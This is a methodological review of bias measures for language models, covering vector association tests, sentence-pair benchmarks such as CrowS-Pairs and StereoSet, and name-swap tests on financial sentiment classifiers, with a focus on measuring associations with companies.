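A fill-in-the-blank test scores a model by the probabilities it gives to words. According to Pikuliak and colleagues, researchers also examine the vectors inside masked models and the models' behaviour on practical tasks, as in name-swap tests. There are also several ways to score whole sentences. These measures often disagree about the same model, sometimes even about the direction of an association, so a tester cannot simply pick the most convenient one.

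### Similarity between vectors

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) imitates the Implicit Association Test, but it measures how similar words' vectors are instead of how fast people press keys. It needs two sets of targets, X and Y, such as flowers and insects, and two sets of attributes, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. The association of one target t is

s(t) = mean of cos(t, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(t, b) over all b in B

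Here cos is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The effect size compares the two sets of targets:

d = [mean of s(x) over X − mean of s(y) over Y] / standard deviation of s over all targets

The test computes its p-value by shuffling the targets between X and Y and counting how often a shuffled difference exceeds the real one. It makes the same double contrast as a fill-in-the-blank test, but uses similarity instead of log-probability.

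WEAT was designed for older models such as GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector. BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence, so the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into a bland sentence like "This is a [word]" and compares the sentences' vectors. Some versions use the vector of the inserted word instead.

Vectors have a practical advantage for testing companies because a name or attribute can have any number of tokens. A tester could therefore use the longer phrases from reputation surveys, which don't fit into a blank. The method also works for encoders that can't fill blanks, such as DeBERTaV3.

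Kurita and colleagues compared WEAT with their log-probability bias score on five associations known from the Implicit Association Test. These are the effect sizes, with an asterisk for results significant at the 0.01 level:

| Association | WEAT on GloVe | WEAT on BERT | Log-probability score on BERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.54* | 0.67 | 0.87* |
| European and African Americans, pleasantness | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.89* |
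| Men and women, career or family | 1.81* | 0.50 | 1.13* |
| Men and women, maths or arts | 1.06 | 0.68 | 0.85* |
| Men and women, science or arts | 1.25* | 0.88 | 0.96* |

On BERT, all five log-probability results are significant, but none of the WEAT results is. Kurita and colleagues conclude that their log-probability method is more sensitive and that WEAT may not be an effective measure for BERT.

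The second row suggests a more mundane explanation for part of the gap. On BERT, WEAT's effect is larger than the log-probability test's, but only the log-probability result is significant. WEAT tests significance by shuffling the targets, and this comparison had only five names left per group. Ten names can form two groups of five in 252 ways, so a result reaches the 0.01 level only if the real grouping is among the two or three most extreme. The log-probability test shuffles the attributes instead, and the original lists of 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words allow far more groupings. The log-probability test also used different inputs, with "black" and "white" in place of names, and "flower" and "insect" in place of a list of species.

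### Does a better test find more bias?

Even if both tests had identical inputs, a larger number of significant results wouldn't prove that one is better, because false positives would also raise that number. Like Bao's studies, these five comparisons include only associations that people are known to have, so they can't show how often either test gives a false positive.

Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, reran several of these tests and found the opposite: vectors gave more significant results than probabilities. They repeated three of Kurita and colleagues' log-probability tests with the same kind of simplified word lists. The racial association replicated (0.91), but the effect size fell from 0.87 to 0.41 for flowers and insects and from 1.12 to 0.54 for career and family, and neither remained significant. The flower result became significant again, at 0.63, when they stopped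 converting the attribute nouns into adjectives.

Researchers also tested CEAT, which measures vectors in thousands of Reddit comments instead of a few templates. With that many sentences, every CEAT result for BERT was statistically significant, including one with an effect size of 0.02.

Programming errors caused some published disagreements. The original SEAT code retrieved the wrong vectors from ELMo, an early contextual model, and a later study built on the same code. Correcting the error changed ELMo's association of men with careers from −0.38 to 1.38.

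Even with the code fixed, the measures disagreed on BERT. Over eight bias tests, Husse and Spitz found a correlation of −0.44 between SEAT with sentence vectors and SEAT with word vectors. The log-probability score correlated with them at 0.23 and −0.14, respectively. Eight tests are too few for precise correlations, but individual results also differ widely. On a test of stereotypes about African American women, the sentence version gave −0.53 and the word version 1.49. Husse and Spitz prefer word vectors, partly because the rest of the sentence can obscure an effect. They consider the choice between vectors and probabilities unresolved, though they found the log-probability score less stable when the word lists changed.

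### Brands and industry sectors

Srivastava and colleagues ran both kinds of test on categories of brands and published one example for each of four models:

| Model | Brand categories | Dimensions of personality | WEAT | Log-probability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | Sports, health | Sincerity, ruggedness | −0.52 | −1.19 |
| RoBERTa | Media, finance | Excitement, sincerity | 0.64 | 0.66 |
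| DistilBERT | Children's brands, department stores | Competence, excitement | −0.97 | −1.12 |
| ALBERT | Technology, beauty | Sophistication, competence | 0.34 | −0.61 |

A positive score links the first category with the first dimension. For ALBERT, WEAT links technology brands with sophistication and beauty brands with competence, while the log-probability score links them the other way round. Both results are significant at the 0.01 level, so a tester who ran only one of the tests would have had no reason to doubt its result. Four examples are too few to show how common such reversals are, but they show that a low p-value doesn't rule one out.

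For single brands, the study used relational inner product association (RIPA), which scores any two brands on an attribute. The score measures how far the attribute's vector points along the direction from one brand's vector to the other's. Srivastava and colleagues combined these scores over many pairs to find the top brand for an attribute.

Among car brands, the top brand for "worthy" was Volvo in BERT, GM in RoBERTa, Jaguar in DistilBERT and Buick in ALBERT. In three of the four models, the same brand also ranked first for "traditional", probably because some brands' vectors lie closer to adjectives in general rather than because the score captures each word's specific meaning. RIPA contrasts two brands but uses only one attribute, so subtracting the score for an opposite attribute should help correct for this.

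Chuang and Yang tested companies with both their buy-or-sell blank and a version of SEAT that compares the vector of "[name] is a stock" with those of "We should buy a stock" and "We should sell a stock". They report a score from each method for each of the 11 sectors. The table ranks the sectors by these published scores, with 1 for the strongest lean towards "buy".

| Sector | BERT, blank | BERT, SEAT | FinBERT, blank | FinBERT, SEAT |
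| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Materials | 1 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Consumer Staples | 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Utilities | 3 | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Industrials | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Consumer Discretionary | 5 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Energy | 6 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Information Technology | 7 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Health Care | 8 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Communication Services | 9 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Financials | 10 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Real Estate | 11 | 6 | 7 | 3 |

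These ranks give a correlation between the two methods of −0.05 for BERT and 0.29 for FinBERT. With only 11 sectors, a correlation must reach about 0.62 to be statistically significant, so moderate agreement is still possible. But a sector's rank on one test is a poor guide to its rank on the other, except for financials, which rank near the bottom in all four columns.

The rankings from BERT and FinBERT correlate at 0.50 on the fill-in-the-blank test and at 0.05 on SEAT. Neither correlation is significant, but if anything, they suggest that the choice of test affects the ranking at least as much as the choice of model.

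Chuang and Yang describe the SEAT scores as preferences within a sector, and take a negative score for Financials to mean that the models prefer some financial stocks to others. Their formula doesn't support this:

d = [mean similarity to "buy" − mean similarity to "sell"] / standard deviation of all these similarities

Each mean covers all companies in the sector, so the numerator is the sector's average lean toward "buy" or "sell". Suppose every bank has a similarity of 0.80 to "buy" and 0.81 to "sell" (invented numbers). The difference is −0.01, the standard deviation is 0.005, and d is −2, the most negative value possible, even though the model treats all banks identically. Differences between banks would bring the score closer to zero.

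The formula also leaves out WEAT's second set of targets. If "[name] is a stock" is closer to the "buy" sentence for almost any name, every sector will look favourable, which is another form of the base-rate problem.

### Pairs of sentences

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are the two best-known sentence-pair benchmarks. A StereoSet pair varies the attribute ("My mother is very overbearing" or "My mother is very accomplished"), while a CrowS-Pairs pair varies the group.

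For CrowS-Pairs, Nangia and colleagues had crowdworkers write sentences that expressed or violated a stereotype about a disadvantaged group in the United States, then copy each sentence and change only the group. Five other people checked each pair, and 1,508 pairs passed.

The two benchmarks also use different scores. Call the words that differ between the two sentences M and the words they share U. The formulas below follow Kaneko and Bollegala (2022), in *Unmasking the Mask*:

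StereoSet score = (1/|M|) Σ log P(w | U), summed over the words w in M

CrowS-Pairs score = Σ log P(w | all other words), summed over the words w in U

StereoSet uses a forced choice without correcting for base rates, while CrowS-Pairs scores each sentence by a pseudo-log-likelihood that leaves out the group words. Both benchmarks report the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher.

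That percentage ignores the size of the difference. A pair whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 5. Liu and Hou (2023), in *Constructing Holistic Measures for Social Biases in Masked Language Models*, try to use the sizes as well. They treat the scores of all stereotypical sentences as one bell curve and the scores of all anti-stereotypical sentences as another. One of their measures uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a kind of distance that depends on which curve it is measured from. It calculates the divergence in both directions and reports the larger value as a percentage of the sum. But if the curves have equal width, the two divergences are equal, so the result is 50, or "unbiased", however far apart the curves are. Averaging the score differences over the pairs would be simpler and keep each sentence matched with its partner.

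Studies that use the same benchmark don't always score it the same way. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) uses the CrowS-Pairs sentences but scores only the words that differ, because pseudo-log-likelihoods may be poorly calibrated. This brings back the advantage for common group names that Nangia and colleagues designed the original score to remove.

### Predicting words the model can see

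Kaneko and Bollegala object to masking altogether. Practical systems such as sentiment classifiers read complete sentences, they argue, so a bias test should too. Their score, All Unmasked Likelihood (AUL), gives the model the whole sentence S and asks it to predict every token anyway:

AUL = (1/|S|) Σ log P(w | S), summed over all tokens w in S

A variant called AULA gives more weight to tokens that receive more of the model's attention.

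They also point out that models are bad at guessing the masked words. BERT's first choice was right for 63% of the tokens in the CrowS-Pairs score and only 2% in the StereoSet score, while with AUL it was right for 83% and 92% on the same two datasets. They consider a bias score unreliable if the predictions behind it are mostly wrong. This argument isn't very convincing for tests that compare two candidate words. "The chess player was [MASK]" has hundreds of good answers, so any one of them will rarely come first, but the model can still give one candidate twice the probability of the other. Every test of a company's reputation would also fail by this standard, since no completion is the correct one.

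Their argument about word frequency is more serious. In Wikipedia and the books used to train BERT, words for advantaged groups tend to be more common than words for disadvantaged groups in all nine CrowS-Pairs categories. To see how this affects scores, they masked every token in both sentences of each pair and had the models predict them all. In most pairs, the more stereotypical sentence is about the disadvantaged group, and RoBERTa preferred it in only 37% of these. In the remaining pairs, the more stereotypical sentence is about the advantaged group, and RoBERTa preferred it in 65%. So even with every word masked, RoBERTa favoured the sentence about the advantaged group in about 63% of the first set and 65% of the second.

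This shows how strong the frequency effect can be, but not that it affects the CrowS-Pairs score. If two fully masked sentences have the same number of tokens, the model receives identical inputs and gives the shared words identical probabilities. Only the words that differ can then change the result, and the CrowS-Pairs score leaves those out. The argument applies better to tests that mask a company's name.

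With AUL, the model's input includes the tokens it has to predict, a problem Liu and Hou call "output evidence leakage". Kaneko and Bollegala anticipated this and shuffled the words in each sentence. Accuracy on CrowS-Pairs fell by 7 to 19 percentage points, which rules out pure copying, because copying wouldn't depend on word order. Still, RoBERTa recovered 81% of the tokens from the shuffled sentences, so it must be copying a good deal.

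BERT's training probably explains the rest. Some of the visible words it has to check are random replacements, so the model learns to estimate whether a word belongs in its sentence. AUL may measure something close to that estimate, which is reasonable to measure but differs from the probability of a word in a blank.

Liu and Hou ran the three scores on the same models. The figures are percentages of stereotypical choices.

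| Score | Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StereoSet score | StereoSet | 57.3 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | StereoSet | 59.8 | 61.1 | 62.1 |
| AUL | StereoSet | 50.3 | 59.1 | 58.1 |
| StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs | 53.3 | 60.2 | 57.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs score | CrowS-Pairs | 58.8 | 65.5 | 60.5 |
| AUL | CrowS-Pairs | 52.9 | 62.4 | 53.3 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the models rank in the same order on all three scores, though the amount of bias measured differs from score to score. On StereoSet, both the amount of bias and which model ranks as most biased depend on the score. Kaneko and Bollegala say that the older scores overestimate bias, but lower figures alone can't establish that.

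As an external check, the researchers tested how well each score for BERT predicted the judgments of six people who had assessed whether each CrowS-Pairs example expresses a bias. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, AULA reached 0.71, AUL 0.68, the CrowS-Pairs score 0.57 and the StereoSet score 0.45. But these people judged sentences, and the scores are supposed to describe a model. An accurate measure of a model with no biases shouldn't be able to predict which sentences people consider biased.

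### What the pairs contain

A good score on a benchmark means little if its sentence pairs are flawed. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) labelled random samples of 100 pairs from several benchmarks. They estimate that only 3% of the pairs in CrowS-Pairs are free of problems, along with 6% of the single-sentence pairs in StereoSet and 0% of the pairs in its other format, which asks the model to choose a following sentence. The title refers to an example in that format, with a context sentence about liking Norwegian salmon (misspelled) and two possible continuations about an exchange student. The dataset lists it as a test of racial stereotypes.

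Many of the problems are minor, such as typos, but accepting pairs with only basic faults like these raises the share of acceptable pairs to just 7% for CrowS-Pairs and 9 to 10% for StereoSet. Some of the other faults make the result meaningless. One pair says that Vince was either poor or rich, "so he had very little money". The benchmark counts a preference for "poor" as bias, even though only "poor" makes sense in that sentence. Another pair contrasts an Asian, nerdy man with a white, outgoing woman, so there is no way to tell which difference affected the score.

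Researchers still use these datasets. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) praises CrowS-Pairs for changing only the group between the two sentences in a pair, but notes that it focuses on the United States and that some of its anti-stereotypical sentences may sound implausible.

A tester could write cleaner pairs for companies by inserting different names into the same sentence and scoring only the shared words. What Blodgett and colleagues call "descriptively true statements" would still be a problem, since an accusation of fraud may be true of one company and false of another. Most companies also have no agreed stereotype to count, so the tester could report the average score difference over many sentences of praise, minus the same average for sentences of criticism, instead of a percentage.

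### How well the model predicts each sentence

Zalkikar and Chandra (2025), in *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality*, go back to masking and defend it on the grounds that predicting masked words is what these models are trained to do. They mask every token in turn and measure how far the original word falls short of the model's first choice, using either ranks or probabilities:

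rank gap = 1 − 1 / (rank of the original word)

probability gap = log P(first choice) − log P(original word)

The score for a sentence is the average rank gap over all its tokens, and a lower score means better predictions. Versions weighted by attention were also tested. One example compares a sentence saying that the poor don't know how to handle their money with the same sentence about the rich. A small version of RoBERTa ranks "money" fifth in the sentence about the poor and fourth in the one about the rich, so the rank gaps are 0.80 and 0.75. After further training on CrowS-Pairs sentences, the ranks are first and second and the gaps are 0 and 0.50, so the model now predicts this word better in the sentence about the poor.

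Zalkikar and Chandra compared seven scores on the CrowS-Pairs data. For the smaller RoBERTa, all seven fall between 58% and 61%. For the smaller BERT, AUL and AULA give 48% and the other five give 59 to 61%. With 1,508 pairs, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so two of the scores find no clear bias in BERT and five find a substantial one. (Kaneko and Bollegala's AUL figure of 53% comes from a version of BERT that distinguishes capital letters.)

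Their test of accuracy is more useful because it has a known answer. They trained four models further on either the stereotypical or the anti-stereotypical sentences, then checked whether each score moved in the expected direction in each of the nine categories, which gives 72 predictions per score. Three of their four scores moved as expected every time and the fourth did so 99% of the time, compared with 94% for the CrowS-Pairs score, 93% for AUL and 88% for AULA.

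However, they tested the models on the sentences they had trained them on. A model that has memorised a sentence will predict all its words better, including the group name. The new scores count the group name and the CrowS-Pairs score doesn't, so the new scores may be better at detecting memorised sentences than at detecting stereotypes.

With one change, the design could work very well for companies. A tester could train a model on articles that praise an invented company, then test it with sentences that share no wording with the articles. A second invented company, mentioned equally often in neutral articles, would show how much of the effect comes from familiarity with the name. This would allow a direct comparison of fill-in-the-blank tests, vector measures and sentence scores, because testers would know which association the model should have.

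### Text written in response to a prompt

Researchers can also test models that write text by giving them an opening that mentions a group and scoring what they write next. *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024) compared three such tests, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten models. Tests that measure the same bias should rank the models by bias in roughly the same order, but the correlation between these tests was only 0.30 for gender and 0.18 for religion.

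Prompt-based bias tests can disagree because their prompts differ in grammar, wording, the kind of text they come from and how strongly they invite a hurtful answer. The tests also score the output differently and cover different groups. For gender, BOLD uses American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias includes transgender and non-binary people. Most of these differences also affect tests of masked models. Two studies of the same company can easily disagree, without either being wrong, if one uses prompts about its shares and the other uses prompts about its products.

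As a remedy, Zayed and colleagues had three chat models each write five paraphrases of the original prompts, tried out combinations of these 15 versions, and kept the combinations for which the tests agreed best. The correlations rose to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion. But 15 paraphrases allow more than 32,000 combinations for each test, and with only ten models to rank, some combinations will agree closely by chance. Averaged over all combinations, agreement didn't improve in the same way. Choosing the prompts using some of the models and then measuring agreement on others would be more convincing. Zayed and colleagues acknowledge that even tests that agree may be measuring the wrong thing.

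### Which measures suit a single company

Most of these measures compare groups, so a tester has to adapt them to study one company:

| Measure | Input | Output | Use for a single company | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill-in-the-blank test with a double contrast | A template, two names and two opposite words | Difference in log-probabilities | Good, with many control names | Depends on the wording |
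| WEAT or SEAT | Two sets of targets and two sets of attributes | Effect size | Limited, as it compares sets of names | Depends on which vector is used |
| RIPA | Two names and one attribute | Position of the attribute between the names | Good for pairs of companies | Some names may score high on any attribute |
| StereoSet score | One sentence with two possible attributes | Percentage of stereotypical choices | Possible with new sentences and control names | Base rates of the attributes |
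| CrowS-Pairs score | Two sentences that differ only in the name | Percentage of stereotypical choices | Good with new sentences and average differences | Counts every shared word, relevant or not |
| AUL | Two complete sentences | Percentage of stereotypical choices | Possible, but the name's own tokens count | The model can see the answer |
| Rank or probability gap | Two sentences with each token masked in turn | Percentage of stereotypical choices | Possible, but the name's own tokens count | Favours familiar names and sentences |
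| Prompted text | The opening of a text | Tone or toxicity of the continuation | Good, but needs a model that writes text | Depends on the prompts and the classifier |

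## Whether the associations change what working systems do

A cloze score describes a model that fills in blanks, but few companies use a model in that form. A bank that wants to sort news about companies fine-tunes BERT or a related model on sentences labelled "positive", "negative" or "neutral". Fine-tuning may weaken the link between a company and a word like "great", leave it unchanged, or add new links from the labelled data. A tester therefore has to examine the fine-tuned classifier to find out whether a company's name affects its output.

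### Changing only the name

The usual method is a name-swap test, which changes only the name in a text and measures how much the output changes. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) begins with the example "I hate" followed by a singer's name. A toxicity classifier scored the sentence 0.90 for Justin Timberlake and 0.69 for Rihanna, on a scale from 0 to 1. A sentiment classifier, which scores from −1 to +1, gave −0.30 for Timberlake and −0.60 for Rihanna. The two classifiers disagreed about which sentence was worse, so a result for one system may not hold for another.

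The main test used 1,000 comments from each of four online sources. Every comment contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she", which the researchers replaced with the names of controversial public figures. They then calculated four measures. The table applies the same idea to companies, with "the company" in place of the pronoun. Its numbers are invented probabilities of the label "positive".

| Sentence | "The company" | Company A | Company B | Company C |
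| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X opened a second plant. | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| X kept its forecast unchanged. | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| X cut 200 jobs. | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

- Score sensitivity is the average change that one name causes. It is +0.08 for Company A, 0 for Company B and −0.10 for Company C.
- Score deviation is the standard deviation across names within a sentence, averaged over sentences (0.08 here).
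- Score range is the highest score minus the lowest within a sentence, also averaged (0.18). It tends to grow with the number of names, so it is comparable only between tests of similar size.
- Label distance compares the sentences that reach a threshold before and after the swap. It is 1 minus the number of sentences on both lists divided by the number on either. With a threshold of 0.5, Company C loses the second sentence and has a distance of 0.5. The average over the three names is 0.17.

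In the real comments, the score range was about 0.11 for toxicity and 0.36 to 0.42 for sentiment. The label distance for toxicity was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. Names made less difference in comments that were already very toxic (correlation −0.48), probably because the other words made the toxicity clear.

Some names should change the score. "It could be the next Enron" is bad news, unlike "It could be the next Apple", and Prabhakaran and colleagues give the example of "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi". They argue that averages over a varied set of sentences still reveal a systematic bias, which seems right as long as few sentences use the name as a comparison. For a study of companies, score sensitivity is the most useful of the four measures because it gives each company its own number.

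### Financial classifiers with unfamiliar names

Son and colleagues ran two name-swap tests on classifiers that judge whether a sentence is good or bad news for a particular company. The first used a template in which one company "rallied" while another "falls into a bear market". The standard deviation of the scores across names ranged from 0.016 to 0.2. Scores for the correct label averaged 0.06 lower when the name was missing from the fine-tuning data.

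For the second test, they built a dataset of 12,613 labelled company mentions from Korean analysts' reports. They fine-tuned three models on it, then tested them on the original test sentences and on a copy with unfamiliar names in place of the real ones. On sentences with several labelled companies, the accuracy of one model, XLM-RoBERTa (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa), fell from 81.42% with the real names to 60.28% with the unfamiliar ones.

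To remedy this, they replaced the target company's name with a special token, [TGT], during both training and testing. The classifier's input is then "Energy stocks rallied while [TGT] falls into a bear market", which doesn't identify the target company. They also tried transfer learning by first fine-tuning on other sentiment datasets.

| XLM-RoBERTa, sentences with several companies | Original names | Unfamiliar names |
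| --- | --- | --- |
| Name visible | 81.42 | 60.28 |
| Name visible, with transfer learning | 83.67 | 58.47 |
| Name hidden by [TGT] | 79.23 | 79.23 |
| Name hidden by [TGT], with transfer learning | 82.91 | 82.91 |

Replacing the name with [TGT] makes the original and altered sentences identical, so the classifier gives the same answers for both, and the two figures for a hidden name must be equal.

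The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 22.63%, which is the percentage-point difference on the altered test set between a model with both [TGT] and transfer learning (82.91%) and a model with neither (60.28%). Masking accounts for 18.95 of those points and transfer learning for 3.68. On the original sentences, the same two models differ by only 1.49 points. When both models get the same transfer learning, the one that sees the names scores higher on the original sentences than the masked one, by 83.67% to 82.91%.

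### Why accuracy fell

The 21-point drop shows that the classifier depends on names, but prejudice for or against companies is only one possible reason. When the name is visible, the classifier receives the sentence followed by the name of the company to judge, and it has to find that company in the sentence. It may do this badly when the name is unfamiliar and give the sentiment about another company instead. Such mix-ups should be rarer in sentences with one labelled company. Accuracy on those sentences fell less, but still by 14 points, from 79.18% to 65.16%.

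The labelled data could explain some of the rest. It contains 4,354 companies with an average of 2.9 mentions each, and for most of them one label is more common than the others. Son and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to link a name to a label without using the rest of the sentence. This shortcut would work on the original test set but fail with new names. The model would learn it during fine-tuning, so a cloze test run beforehand couldn't detect it.

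The results vary a lot with the training procedure. Across the 13 versions that were given the names, the effect of the swap on sentences with several companies ranged from a gain of 0.16 points to a loss of 38.58. The same Korean version of RoBERTa lost 38.58 points with one form of transfer learning and 6.55 with another. Associations from pre-training can't explain that difference, because both versions started with the same ones.

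Swapping names between companies equally familiar to the model would be a better test of prejudice. If accuracy held up, the problem would be unfamiliar names. If the model rated a sentence more positive whenever it mentioned certain companies, it would be associating sentiment with the names themselves.

Other swaps in financial text have produced much smaller effects. In *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) changed words about gender, race and physical features in 16,969 financial sentences, which gave 125,161 pairs. When they changed one characteristic at a time, Araci's FinBERT changed its label in 0.58% of pairs and FinGPT, a generative model with 7 billion parameters, in 6.05%. They didn't swap company names, and some of their swaps alter the news itself, such as "American" to "Chinese" or "CEO" to "Assistant".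 Two of their classifiers have different designs but changed their labels on exactly the same pairs, which suggests an error, such as loading the same model twice.

They also tested whether changes in one model's output predict changes in another's. They ranked the pairs by how far a small classifier's probabilities moved, and the top 20% contained 73% of the label changes in FinMA, another generative model. For FinGPT, the ranking worked no better than a random order. Since one model's behaviour predicts another's so unevenly, a cloze score may also be an unreliable guide to what a working system does.

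### What hiding the name may lose

Whether a classifier should ignore the name depends on its purpose. Son and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the text alone how a sentence would affect the company's market value. By that standard, the name should make no difference. But an investor may want a classifier that uses background knowledge. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) points out that an announcement may reinforce a negative outlook if it comes from a retailer close to bankruptcy. A classifier given only a placeholder for the name can't take this into account.

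Finance researchers often hide names for a different reason, to avoid look-ahead bias. A model's training text may include what happened to a company after an old news story, which makes the model's "predictions" from that story look better than they are. Some researchers replace the name with a placeholder such as "FIRM_1", while others paraphrase the whole text to remove further clues. Paraphrasing hides the company more thoroughly but can lose more information.

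Replacing a company's name with [TGT] hides only that company. In a sentence like "Tesla fell after [TGT] cut its prices", any association the model has with Tesla can still affect its answer. The context may also reveal the hidden company, for example by naming its products.

On Son and colleagues' original test set, the classifier does slightly better when it sees company names than when it sees [TGT]. The names may provide useful knowledge about the companies, or a shortcut that works only because the training and test sentences come from the same period. Testing both versions on sentences from a few years later would help to distinguish these explanations. If the classifier has learned associations that no longer hold, the version that sees the names should do worse than the version with [TGT].

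### Whether a cloze score predicts these effects

None of the studies discussed here compares companies' cloze scores with a classifier's errors on texts about those companies. Son and colleagues come closest, but the words "great" for Tesla and "dangerous" for Ford come from FinBERT in English, while their accuracy results come from three other models in Korean. The researchers don't check whether a company with favourable completions gets more favourable labels.

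The closest evidence is about gender. Kurita and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's vectors to decide which of two people, if either, a pronoun refers to. The training data had equal numbers of male and female pronouns, but the classifier gave "neither" an average probability of 13.9% for female pronouns and 11.5% for male ones.

They then scored the topics of each text with their log-probability bias score, using the template "[TARGET] are interested in [ATTRIBUTE]". The classifier failed to connect a female pronoun with anyone more often in texts whose topics leaned male, with a rank correlation of 0.207. The correlation is highly significant because there were so many texts, but it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in ranks, so the phrase "highly correlated" in the paper's introduction is an overstatement. The texts also came from the classifier's training data. There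 is no matching figure for male pronouns, so texts on male-leaning topics may just be harder for both genders.

Delobelle and colleagues compared models instead of texts. Across five masked language models, they correlated several bias scores, including the log-probability score, with three measures of gender bias in practical tasks, such as predicting people's professions from their biographies. They found no tangible evidence of a general link, although some vector-based scores correlated strongly with bias in the biography task. With only five models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers recommend testing for bias on practical tasks.

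Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) had far more data in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They trained word vectors of the same older type as GloVe and increased or reduced the bias in them. After each change, they measured the bias with WEAT, trained a system on the vectors, and measured how much the system's accuracy differed between groups.

In a task about what pronouns refer to, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that the two measures correlated moderately for one type of vector but not for the other. In English hate speech detection, the correlation with one of the two accuracy measures was positive when they changed the vectors directly and negative when they changed the training text. They expect more complex models to behave no better, but they didn't test BERT or cloze scores.

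Part of the problem may be that the paired tests measure different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis with WEAT word lists taken from the practical tasks. The correlations become moderate to high for pronouns but stay near zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that a strong correlation can also disappear. An internal bias measure predicted bias in practical tasks well when researchers calculated both on the same dataset, but it explained only 2.5% of the variation when they calculated it on a different one.

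This suggests that cloze templates about companies should resemble the texts the classifier will read. A score from "We should [MASK] the Nokia stock" may be largely unrelated to how a classifier treats a headline about Nokia's earnings.

Most of these studies also ask a slightly different question from the one that matters for companies. They test whether a model with more bias overall leads to a more biased system. A company tester wants to know whether, within one model, the companies with worse cloze scores also get worse treatment. A direct test would be cheap:

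1. Choose about 100 companies of similar fame, with names of the same number of tokens.
2. Calculate a double contrast for each in the model before fine-tuning, with varied templates.
3. Fine-tune the model on labelled sentences that mention none of these companies.
4. Insert every name into the same few hundred headlines and calculate its score sensitivity relative to the average name.
5. Correlate the two sets of numbers.

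With 100 companies, a correlation above about 0.20 would be significant. The tester should repeat the fine-tuning several times with different random seeds, because a name's effect might change between runs.

### When a blank becomes a prompt

Testers can also give a generative model a text about a company and ask for a rating or a decision. This looks like a cloze test with a longer sentence, but there are important differences:

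| | Masked model with a blank | Generative model with a prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Predict the word a writer used | Follow an instruction |
| Result | A probability for every vocabulary entry | Usually one answer, drawn at random according to the probabilities |
| Same input twice | Same result | The answer may change |
| Possible answers | Any single token | Often a list in the prompt, whose order can matter |
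| Failure | The probability goes to irrelevant words | The model refuses or ignores the format |

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, keep the generative test as close as possible to a forced choice. They describe two or more unnamed portfolios by expected return and risk and have the model reply with a single token, such as A or B. If u_A and u_B are the model's raw scores for the two tokens, then

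log[P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) / τ

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. For models with public weights, they read the scores directly. They also report the share of total probability that goes to the permitted answers, which Chuang and Yang do not report for their buy-or-sell test.

All twelve models tested were risk averse, to different degrees. They ranked portfolios consistently, but the strength of a preference sometimes changed when an option moved to another position or when the list gained a clearly inferior option. A company test should therefore present the options in both orders. Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.7 when A means "buy" and 0.6 when A means "sell" (invented numbers). The log odds of buying are 0.85 in the first order and −0.41 in the second. Their average is 0.22, a much weaker lean toward buying than in the first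 order alone.

Commercial models often don't provide their probabilities, so testers have to estimate them from repeated answers. If a model chooses "buy" in 70 of 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the log odds is about 0.85 ± 0.43. The two companies in the earlier worked example differed by 0.29, so telling them apart at these odds would take more than 400 runs for each, compared with one run of a masked model.

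### Ratings with and without the company name

*Evaluating Company-specific Biases in Financial Sentiment Analysis using Large Language Models* compares ratings of about 10,000 Japanese earnings reports from 2019 to 2023. Seven models rated each text from 1 to 5, with and without the company name in the prompt. These percentages follow from the study's published counts:

| Model | Higher with the name | Lower with the name | Any change |
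| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 4.8% | 17.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.7% | 16.9% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.5% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.3% | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3.0% | 16.2% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.1% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The paper says roughly 10 to 20% of ratings changed for each model, but the share was 33% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 3% for Qwen2-7B, which gave usable answers for fewer than a fifth of the reports. All seven models are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

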